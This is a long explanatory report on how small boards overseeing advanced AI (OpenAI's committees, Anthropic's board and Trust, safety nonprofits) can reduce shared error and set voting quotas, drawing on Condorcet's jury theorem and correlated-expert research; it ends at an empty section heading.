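# How Small Boards Should Make High-Stakes Decisions About Advanced AI

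## Which boards decide about advanced AI, and what they decide

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and is responsible for keeping the organisation to its legal purpose. It leaves nearly everything else to executives. Anthropic explained in 2023, when it announced its own governance structure, that a board selects and oversees the leaders, who hire and manage the staff. Directors act by voting, so one director alone cannot order a product off the market.

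A few small boards now have authority over advanced AI systems. The best known are those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nonprofits that work on AI safety also have small boards. Members of these boards sometimes face choices that they may not be able to reverse, such as whether to release a powerful model. Organisations give such choices to several people in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. They can't do this if they all make the same mistake, so the central question about these boards is how to prevent that.

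### OpenAI

OpenAI has one board for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and another for its business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the conditions on which the state would not oppose the restructuring, and in it OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose new directors, as they do at most charities. It had eight directors at the end of 2025, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board in September 2026.

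The Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as a committee of its own board, handles safety questions. At first it could only advise. In September 2024, OpenAI gave it authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). Its members then were Zico Kolter, who chairs it and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Inside Philanthropy notes that D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023. Christiano has since joined the committee. Under the 2025 memorandum, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

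Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee may intervene. The committee therefore decides whether to stop a release that the chief executive has already approved, and the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

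Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. One of the Delaware attorney general's conditions, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, should not serve on the company's board. Kolter stays off that board, but he may attend all its meetings as an observer and receives whatever information its directors regularly get, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano sits on both boards, while Stokel-Walker describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's. Stokel-Walker's account is probably right, because it fits Delaware's condition, whose deadline was the month after Christiano joined,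 and because Christiano (2026) mentions only the nonprofit in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a quorum (the number of directors who must be present for a valid vote) or a rule for ties. Where an organisation sets no rule, Delaware's default is that a majority of all the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present passes a motion. A tie therefore defeats the motion, so if the committee split evenly over halting a release, the release would not be halted.

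### Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, one of them subject to an additional approval. A general vote of shareholders elects the other three. The founders control that vote because a company they own together holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes this arrangement from the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders, and that the share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

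The Trust has five seats and had four trustees in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

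Anthropic's trustees choose directors and have a right to advance notice of certain actions, but they do not vote on models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and the Trust to stay out of day-to-day business. The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

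*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the most detailed public account of how Anthropic's board votes. The writer read the charter in force in early October, before the offering. Six of the board's seven seats were then filled. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, held the common shareholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. The chief executive broke tied votes, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

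The Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had opposed a release and the other three had favoured it, Dario Amodei's casting vote would have allowed the release, whereas Delaware's default rule would have blocked it. Nothing public suggests that the six ever divided this way. Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms the seven seats and their division into four and three. It mentions no tie-break or quorum, so it is uncertain whether the casting vote survived the new charter.

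It is also unclear which decisions reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus explicitly requiring that the directors decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### A small safety nonprofit

The typical AI safety nonprofit is much simpler. It has at most a few dozen staff, who do research, test models or work on policy, and perhaps three to seven directors. The directors are usually unpaid, and they choose their own successors. One is often the founder or executive director, and the rest tend to be researchers, donors or former colleagues from the same field. Under the common majority rule, two people are a quorum on a board of three. If only two attend, both must agree to pass anything, but together they can commit the whole organisation. Such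 a board has no Trust or attorney general's agreement to constrain it, and journalists rarely look at it.

### The decisions at issue

All these boards approve budgets and accounts, and ordinary practice works well enough for that. This report covers a smaller set of decisions, each a motion that the board can approve or refuse. The board makes a *wrong go* when it approves an action it should have refused, and a *wrong stop* when it refuses an action it should have approved.

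| Motion | Wrong go | Wrong stop | Can the board take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | An unsafe model reaches the public | People go without a useful and safe model | It can withdraw a hosted model, but not a copy that others have downloaded |
| Pause development | Work halts over a danger that was not there | Work continues into a real danger | It can end a pause, though it may not regain lost ground on rivals |
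| Remove the chief executive | A good leader goes | A bad leader stays | Seldom, and at a high price |
| Change the legal structure | The organisation gives up a safeguard that it needed | It keeps a form that starves it of capital | Seldom, once investors hold new rights |
| Accept a laboratory's money (nonprofit) | The funder gains a hold on the nonprofit's judgement | Sound work goes unfunded | It can return the money, but not so easily its reputation |
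| Publish a dangerous finding (nonprofit) | Attackers learn a method | Defenders stay ignorant of a weakness | It can publish later, but cannot unpublish |

Whether caution means voting yes or no depends on the motion. A director who fears an unsafe release should worry most about wrongly passing a motion to "release the model", but about wrongly rejecting a motion to "pause development" or "halt the release". The same fear, facts and voting rule can therefore produce opposite results depending on who has to put the motion. OpenAI's committee comes in after the chief executive has decided, so it faces the second kind of motion, and any rule that makes that motion harder to pass makes an unsafe release more likely.

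### Why these decisions are hard

Boards rarely make high-stakes decisions about advanced AI, so few directors have had the chance to learn from their own record. A director of an insurance company may see hundreds of risks that resemble one another in a career, while hardly anyone has voted twice on removing the head of an AI laboratory.

Even directors who decide often may learn little, because feedback comes late or not at all. If a board withholds a model, nobody finds out what its release would have done. If a board approves a risky release and nothing bad happens, the decision may still have been reckless, because even reckless releases usually cause no harm. Christiano puts the risk that accelerating AI progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these figures are his personal beliefs and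 do not come from a precise model. Suppose a director thinks the true one-year figure is equally likely to be 4% or 0.4%. After a year without catastrophe, the director should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 49%, because the year provided almost no evidence about which figure is right.

Management supplies most of what the board knows. At OpenAI, the assessment of a model starts with an internal group, and the company prepares the board papers that Kolter has a right to see. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) records that the company's president also chairs the board. Executives choose which tests to run and which results to summarise, and they are usually the people who want the action approved, though none of this implies that they mislead anyone. Outsiders can't do much to correct for management's influence. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told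 Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

Some of the outcomes are final. Christiano expects that if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better methods for aligning it, they will permanently lose control of it. Readers may think this far less likely than he does, but a board that takes the possibility seriously cannot rely on the usual remedy of noticing a bad decision and reversing it.

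### Competence, shared error and disagreement about values

Suppose a board must answer a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A member's *competence*, written *p*, is the probability that the member gets it right when judging alone. A member who answers by tossing a coin has a *p* of 0.5. A well-informed director might have a *p* of 0.7 on some questions and less than 0.5 on others, for example when a persuasive but mistaken briefing misleads most of its readers.

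A board of highly competent members can still decide badly if they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. This tendency is called *shared error*, or correlated error in statistics, and it arises when members rely on the same sources, training, incentives or advisers. If five directors read the same summary of a set of safety tests, and the summary omits the test that failed, their five votes carry little more information than one.

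So few people understand advanced AI that the same person may serve at several institutions meant to provide independent checks. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now helps to oversee safety at OpenAI. That is a strong record for the post, but if Christiano is wrong about something in AI, the same mistake could have reached four institutions that outsiders might count as separate checks. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raises a different worry. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Kreps speaks of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that what they are doing is good for humanity. Choosing outsiders, as Anthropic's Trust has done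 with a central banker and an astrophysicist, may reduce the overlap in background, but it may also lower technical competence or leave the newcomers more dependent on management's account.

Neither term applies to every disagreement between directors. If one director puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% and another at 0.4%, they disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is badly wrong. If both say 4%, but only one accepts that risk for the sake of new medicines, they disagree about values. No later event will show which of them is right, and it makes no sense to assign a *p* to either judgment.

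The law treats this second kind of disagreement differently at the two companies. When directors of OpenAI's business decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained, because it prevents directors from giving any weight to shareholders' profits. Anthropic's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. The filing's summary of that duty attaches no weights to the three, so two Anthropic directors could agree on every probability and still, in good conscience, vote opposite ways. OpenAI's rule leaves less room for such disagreement,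 but its directors could still differ over how to weigh an earlier cure against avoiding a disaster, since both would benefit humanity.

Disagreement about how likely harm is can easily be confused with disagreement about how much risk to accept, because a director who wants a release for commercial reasons will generally find it more comfortable to say that the risk is low. The chair can separate the two by asking each director to estimate the probability of serious harm and to state the highest probability at which they would still approve. If the estimates differ, more tests or a better exchange of information may bring them closer. If only the limits differ, further evidence about the model is unlikely to help, and the board needs a voting rule.

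## Why shared error limits what a board can know

How well directors can correct each other's mistakes on a question of fact depends on how many directors there are, how competent they are and how often they are wrong at the same time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first theorem on the subject in 1785, and much of the later work relaxes its assumptions.

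### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that every member has the same competence *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that the members judge independently, so that whether one member is right gives no clue about whether another is. It follows that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. (The group needs an odd number of members, so that nobody has to break a tie.)

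With *n* members, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of members who are right. The product of powers is the probability that *k* particular members are right and the others wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing those *k*. On a board of three with *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five members reach 83.7%, and nine reach 90.1%.

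The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. In three tosses, the wrong side can easily come up twice. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones settles close to *p*, the probability that any one toss is correct, so if *p* is above one half, most tosses will be correct.

### The shared-source model

A secret ballot stops directors from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because whatever influenced one director probably influenced the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room among these common causes. If one director is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

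A simple model gives a sense of how much shared error reduces a board's accuracy. With probability *c*, every member follows one common source, which is right with probability *p*. Otherwise the members judge independently, and each is right with probability *p*. Either way, each member is right with probability *p*, so *c* affects only how often their errors coincide.

In this model *c* is also the correlation between any two votes. Two members are both right with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*², compared with *p*² if their votes were independent. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the difference, *cp*(1 − *p*), is the covariance of the two votes. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote, *p*(1 − *p*), gives *c*.

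The majority is right with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*P*ₙ. For *p* = 0.7 this gives:

| Members | Independent (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% |

With *c* = 0.5, a board's accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however many members it has. The ceiling is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*), because the source misleads everyone with probability *c*(1 − *p*), leaving no one to outvote the error. Halving *c* to 0.25 raises a five-member board's accuracy from 76.8% to 80.3%, about as much as adding four members would.

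A better source also helps. Suppose the common source is right 90% of the time, while the directors' own competence stays at 0.7. With *c* = 0.5, a board of five is right 86.8% of the time, which is higher than a board of any size could reach with the weaker source. A board that can't reduce its dependence on management's papers can still gain a good deal by having someone check them.

Shared error also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the board is right. Five independent members with *p* = 0.7 are all wrong about once in 400 decisions, but with *c* = 0.5 they are all wrong about once in seven. A unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time when members are independent, but only 74.2% of the time with *c* = 0.5, hardly better than the 70% for a three-to-two vote. A chair who treats unanimity as near-proof is therefore assuming independence. A four-to-one vote is right 92.7% of the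 time, since in this model a single dissent means that the members did not all follow the source. Real directors can follow a source partly, or follow it and still disagree about what it implies, so these results don't show that boards should distrust unanimity more than a split.

### How the pattern of correlation matters

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a large group can still approach certainty when its members' votes are correlated, if the average covariance between them is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extended the result to many other voting rules, on the condition that the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. A large electorate could meet that condition if most voters have little influence on most others. A board whose members all read the same papers does not meet it, because in the shared-source model the covariance between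 two members stays at *cp*(1 − *p*) however many join. Adding members therefore does not raise the ceiling.

On a small board, lowering the average correlation between directors may not make the majority more accurate. Suppose one director out of five always judges independently, while the other four follow a common source half the time. The average correlation over the ten pairs of directors falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the majority is still right only 76.8% of the time, because the four outvote the fifth whenever they follow the source. Making a second director independent doesn't improve accuracy, because the remaining three are still a majority. Making a third independent raises it to 81.0%. An independent director may also change colleagues' minds, an effect these figures leave out.

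In the shared-source model, adding members with *p* above one half never makes the majority less accurate. It can in a model Serguei Kaniovski studied, which fixes the correlation between each pair of votes and assumes no further correlation among three or more. With *p* = 0.55 and a correlation of 0.4, his model gives an accuracy of 55.0% for one member, 54.5% for a majority vote of three members and 52.0% for a majority vote of five. The shared-source model with the same values gives 55.0%, 56.5% and 57.6%.

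The difference comes from how the errors cluster. If five members with *p* = 0.55 judge independently, exactly three of them are right in 34% of decisions, the most common way for the majority to be right. In Kaniovski's model, that share falls to 2%, while the share of decisions in which exactly four members are wrong rises from 11% to 26%. For a board of three in that model, the majority is less reliable than a single member whenever the correlation exceeds one third. Nobody knows which model better describes the board of an AI laboratory, so a board should allow for the possibility that an extra member will make its decisions less reliable.

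A third pattern arises when members defer to a colleague, as they might on a board with one recognised expert in AI. Philip Boland and colleagues analysed groups in which each member independently decides whether to copy an opinion leader. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports that a very large group is still almost certain to reach the right answer only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each member's chance of being right. For *p* = 0.7, that limit is about 29%. Above it, most members of such a group vote wrongly whenever the leader is wrong.

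On a board of five where each member, including the leader, has a competence of 0.7 and the other four each copy the leader half the time, the majority is right 73.0% of the time, only three points better than the leader alone. If the leader's competence is 0.9 and the others stay at 0.7, the same copying raises the board's accuracy to 90.2%, slightly above the 89.0% it would reach if nobody copied. Deferring to an expert can improve the board's decisions, but the board then provides almost no check on the expert.

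### Evidence that misleads everyone

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann start from the causes of correlation between members' judgments. If we hold fixed the evidence and other influences that members share, their remaining differences may well be independent. For example, one member reads a table more carefully and another remembers a relevant case. This makes Condorcet's independence assumption plausible, but not the assumption that every member is more likely to be right than wrong. A juror who is right in most trials may still be wrong in nearly every trial where an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on camera. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the two assumptions can almost never be justified together.

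Their own theorem uses a weaker assumption about competence. Members may be right less than half the time on some problems, as long as a competence of, say, 0.7 is at least as common as one of 0.3, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but at best a group matches the verdict that its shared evidence supports. Its reliability therefore approaches a limit equal to the probability that this evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

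Suppose that in five decisions out of six the evidence is sound and each director reads it correctly with probability 0.8, while in the sixth it is misleading and each director is right with probability only 0.2. Average competence is again 0.7. Enlarging the board from five directors to nine raises its overall accuracy from 79.5% to 82.0%, and adding more directors brings it closer to a limit of 83.3%. But on the decisions where the evidence is misleading, going from five directors to nine lowers the board's accuracy from 5.8% to 2.0%.

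New evidence can raise the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so each additional doctor adds information as well as another interpretation. Similarly, a board can get new information by paying for a second safety test of a model, while appointing another director to read the first test adds only another interpretation. Separate tests can still share a fault, as when something in the patient's body spoils all of them. Two evaluators who ask an AI model the same questions could miss the same danger.

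### When members are more often wrong than right

If *p* is below one half, Condorcet's theorem reverses, and a larger board is less likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. With *p* = 0.4, the majority is right 31.7% of the time on a board of five independent members and 26.7% on a board of nine. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when members differ in competence, the probability that the majority is right tends to zero as the group grows if average competence is below one half. A small board can still be right more often than not. In one of their examples, three members are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong, so average competence is 0.48, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time.

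On a new question about AI, each director may be less than 50% likely to be right, even if they are right about most things. Suppose that ten models in a row passed a set of tests and proved harmless, and that the eleventh is dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. Everything the directors learned from the first ten would suggest that the eleventh is safe, and the most experienced directors may be the most confident that it is. This example shows how directors could be misled, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

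Rare dangers cause the same problem even when no papers are misleading. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a director correctly recognises 95% of the safe models but only 40% of the dangerous ones. The director's overall competence is almost 0.9. A majority of five such directors, judging independently, is right 93% of the time overall but recognises only 32% of the dangerous models. The board is more accurate overall than one director, but it approves dangerous models more often. A board should therefore ask about competence separately for safe and dangerous models, and may want a different quota for each kind of error.

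Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a reply to worries about incompetence: people who learn that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments and become usually right. A weather forecaster can do this because forecasters soon find out whether their forecasts were right. Directors who never learn what a withheld model would have done can't tell whether their judgments need reversing.

### How correlated experts' errors are

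Researchers have measured shared error among experts in several fields, though apparently not among directors deciding about AI. Driver, Trapani and Urga cite studies that found that forecasts of company earnings, unemployment and the wider economy were correlated.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used 28 expert panels assembled by Delft University of Technology. The experts had answered questions with known numerical answers, and the researchers recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth. One panel, from a study for American and European nuclear safety authorities, had eight experts on how released material disperses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.55, and all eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions. If each expert had kept the same tendency to guess high or low but their errors had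 been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question.

Five investment managers forecasting office rents had a lower average correlation, 0.32, and the test did not reject independence for their panel. It rejected independence in about half of all the panels, which Kallen and Cooke thought might be less than many people would expect. The number of questions explains much of this. Among the panels with a reported result, the test rejected independence in nine of the ten with more than 20 questions, but in only three of the sixteen with fewer. Those smaller sets of questions probably provided too little data to reveal a correlation.

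*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) analysed every study in the Delft database. In studies with correlation between experts, statistical models that allowed for it made better forecasts than models that did not.

None of these correlations directly estimates *c*. Two experts who both underestimate a risk may still vote correctly on whether it exceeds a limit, if the limit is far enough from the true value. The effect of correlation is easier to calculate for numerical estimates. If *n* unbiased estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With *r* = 0.5, the average of five estimates is as precise as that of 1.7 independent ones, and adding more estimates can never raise this number above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985),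 in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) likewise reports sharply diminishing gains from averaging more forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

People can make the same mistakes without working together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written separately at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than independent failures would explain. In Broomell and Budescu's model of why experts agree, correlation among the cues the experts use matters most. Directors who rely on the same few indicators would therefore tend to be wrong about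 the same things, even if they worked alone.

### What a board can do without measuring *p* or *c*

A board that makes only a few such decisions will never have enough verdicts to estimate its members' competence or correlation. In the Delft panels, even a dozen questions with known answers were usually too few to detect dependence. Trying to estimate them anyway can do harm. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that errors in estimating skill and correlation may explain why simple methods, such as treating experts as equally skilled, often do better when past data are scarce.

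But many choices don't require the numbers. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that their theorems need only inequalities, such as competence above one half. In the shared-source model, lowering *c* always helps if *p* is above one half. Even choosing between reducing shared error and enlarging the board requires only a rough guess. On a board of five, halving *c* does more good than adding four members if *c* is above about 0.57, for any *p* between one half and one. At *p* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.35.

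The condition on *p* matters because when *p* is below one half, shared error makes the board more likely to be right. With *p* = 0.4, a board of five is right 35.9% of the time when *c* = 0.5, but only 31.7% of the time when its members are independent. A board can't tell in advance which of its questions are of this kind. But it chooses its members and procedures for all its future questions, so that choice should depend on how its directors do across the whole range. If they are usually better than chance, reducing shared error is a sound policy, even though it will occasionally make a bad decision more likely.

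Directors can also look for the causes of correlation. Before a vote, each could list the tests, documents and people that most influenced their view. If five lists lead back to one internal summary, the board knows that its votes share a source, without having to estimate how correlated they are. Over a longer period, directors could borrow the Delft method and answer dozens of questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how a new model will score on a planned test. Their errors would show whether they tend to be too optimistic together. Good results would be weaker evidence of how well they would judge an unfamiliar danger, since the practice questions would cover more familiar subjects.

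## How many votes should be needed to act

Even after a board has reduced its members' shared error, it must decide how many of them have to agree before it acts. A higher quota makes the board less likely to wrongly go ahead but more likely to wrongly hold back. The best quota therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm and on how much shared error remains.

### Five directors under different rules

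Suppose that five directors judge independently, and that each has a competence of 0.75 both on actions the board should approve and on actions it should refuse. A majority approves an action the board should refuse when at least three directors are wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time. In the table, the wrong-go rate is the share of bad actions that the board approves, and the wrong-stop rate is the share of good actions that it refuses.

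| Rule for approving an action | Wrong go | Wrong stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one director can approve | 76.3% | 0.1% |
| Three votes (simple majority) | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three votes, including one named director's | 6.5% | 28.8% |
| Four votes (supermajority) | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Five votes (unanimity) | 0.1% | 76.3% |

Unanimity gives every director a veto. A board could instead give a veto to only one person, such as the chair of its safety committee, as in the third row. If that person is no more competent than the others, either a simple majority or a four-vote quota does better, however harmful each of the two errors is.

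### Deriving the quota from the costs

Let *R* be the cost of a wrong go divided by the cost of a wrong stop. With *p* = 0.75, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the action is right by *p*/(1 − *p*) = 3, and each vote against divides them by 3. If *k* of *n* directors vote in favour, the odds become

$$O \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

where *O* is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone votes. The board should approve when the result exceeds *R*, because approving then has the lower expected cost.

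If the prior odds are even, a three-to-two vote in favour gives odds of 3 to 1 that acting is right, a four-to-one vote 27 to 1, and a unanimous vote 243 to 1. A simple majority is therefore enough if mistakenly acting is less than 3 times as bad as mistakenly holding back. If it is more than 3 times as bad, the board should require four votes, and if it is more than 27 times as bad, all five. If it is more than 243 times as bad, even a unanimous vote does not justify acting.

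A board that uses the wrong quota can do worse than one that refuses every motion. Suppose *R* is 10, and count the loss from a wrong stop as 1. The average loss per decision is 0.57 under a simple majority, 0.26 with a quota of four and 0.39 under unanimity. Refusing every motion would give an average loss of 0.50.

Directors can use this method without putting a number on the harm of a catastrophe. If a director would approve a release only when the chance that it is a mistake is below some limit *t*, the implied *R* is (1 − *t*)/*t*. A limit of 10% gives an *R* of 9 and a quota of four. A limit of 1% gives 99, which requires all five votes. A limit of 0.1% gives 999, which even a unanimous vote of this board can't meet, so the board would need stronger evidence. If new tests raised each director's competence to 0.9, and their errors stayed independent, a unanimous vote would give odds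 of 59,049 to 1.

Prior odds matter as much as the harm from mistakes. If nine out of ten actions brought to the board are sound, every threshold is nine times higher, so the board needs a fourth vote only when *R* exceeds 27. But directors should not estimate the prior odds from the same papers they use to decide how to vote, because that would count the evidence twice.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in the 1980s. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one evaluator can approve it. They later analysed committees whose quotas fall between these two extremes. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. The worse the pool of proposals, the more approvals an organisation should require. This agrees with the formula above, since a worse pool means lower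 prior odds.

### What shared error does to a supermajority

Now suppose that the directors have a common source, which all five follow with probability *c* = 0.3, as in the shared-source model.

| Votes needed | Wrong go | Wrong stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Four | 8.6% | 33.2% |
| Five | 7.6% | 60.9% |

When directors rely on a common source, requiring unanimity instead of a simple majority only halves the chance of approving a bad action, whereas it made that error about a hundred times rarer when they were independent. No voting threshold can reduce the chance below 7.5%, the probability that the common source misleads everyone. All five directors approve a good action 39.1% of the time and a bad one 7.6% of the time, so unanimous approval is only about 5 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, compared with 243 times for independent directors.

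With even prior odds, a quota of four is still better than a simple majority once *R* exceeds 3, but a quota of five is never the best choice. If *R* is above about 7.8, the board does better by refusing every motion than by using any quota. At that threshold, a director accepts at most an 11% chance that approval is a mistake, which is not a strict standard for releasing a dangerous model. A board with a stricter standard needs evidence that doesn't come from the common source, because requiring more votes can't meet that standard.

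In this model, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one. But a board could not sensibly approve motions with four votes and reject those with five, because when all five members supported a motion, one of them could get it approved by voting against it.

Successive approvals have the same weakness. Suppose a chief executive with a competence of 0.75 must approve a release, and a committee of five like the one above can then halt it by majority vote. If all six people judge independently, a bad release gets past both stages 2.6% of the time. If all six follow the same source 30% of the time, the figure rises to 9.3%. OpenAI's release procedure has this general form, so its protection depends heavily on whether the committee has information the chief executive lacked.

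Serguei Kaniovski and Alexander Zaigraev looked for a quota that a group could use without knowing how correlated its members' votes are. They proved that when members are equally competent and every pair of votes has the same correlation, there is a quota at which correlation does not affect the probability of a correct verdict. More correlation makes a correct verdict less likely at lower quotas and more likely at higher ones.

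The shared-source example is similar. When *c* rises from 0 to 0.3, the chance that a good action gets at least three votes falls from 89.6% to 85.3%, but the chance that it gets at least four rises from 63.3% to 66.8%. The quota at which this change would have no effect lies between three and four votes, so a board of five can't set it.

Their result is also of limited help because the robust quota may be less accurate than a simple majority. It doesn't protect against the worse error either, because a wrong go becomes more likely at every quota from three to five in the shared-source example.

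Angere, Olsson and Genot go further and advise against any requirement above a simple majority. They simulated juries whose members deliberate and update their beliefs, and judged the results by a measure of value designed for jury trials. A board can use its own cost ratio instead. Even with *c* = 0.3, a ratio between 3 and about 7.8 favours a quota of four.

### Giving some directors more votes

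If directors differ in competence, one person, one vote may waste information. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that when members judge independently and the two errors cost the same, the most accurate rule gives member *i* a weight of

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each member's vote has a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. If the prior odds are even and both kinds of error are equally bad, the board should choose the side with the greater total weight. If instead a wrong decision to act is *R* times as bad as a wrong decision not to act, the weight in favour must exceed the weight against by at least the logarithm of *R*.

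Suppose one director, the expert, has a competence of 0.9 and the other four have 0.7. The expert's weight is 2.20 and each of the others' is 0.85, so the expert prevails unless all four disagree. Weighted voting is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary majority. If the others had a competence of only 0.6, their combined weight would be 1.62, less than the expert's, so the best rule would let the expert decide alone.

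The weights also help show when new members would be useful. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that adding two members improves a group if the newcomers' combined weight exceeds that of any single existing member. If a board's best director has a competence of 0.9, two newcomers who are as competent as each other would each need a competence above 0.75 to meet this condition.

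The weakness of this method is that someone has to know who the expert is. If the supposed expert's competence is really 0.7, like everyone else's, the weights above reduce the board's accuracy from 83.7% to 76.6%. That loss of about seven points is larger than the gain from being right about the expert, which is fewer than three points. Boards rarely have a record from which to judge members' competence, and the formula also assumes that members judge independently, so equal votes are safer for most boards.

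### When directors vote against their own judgment

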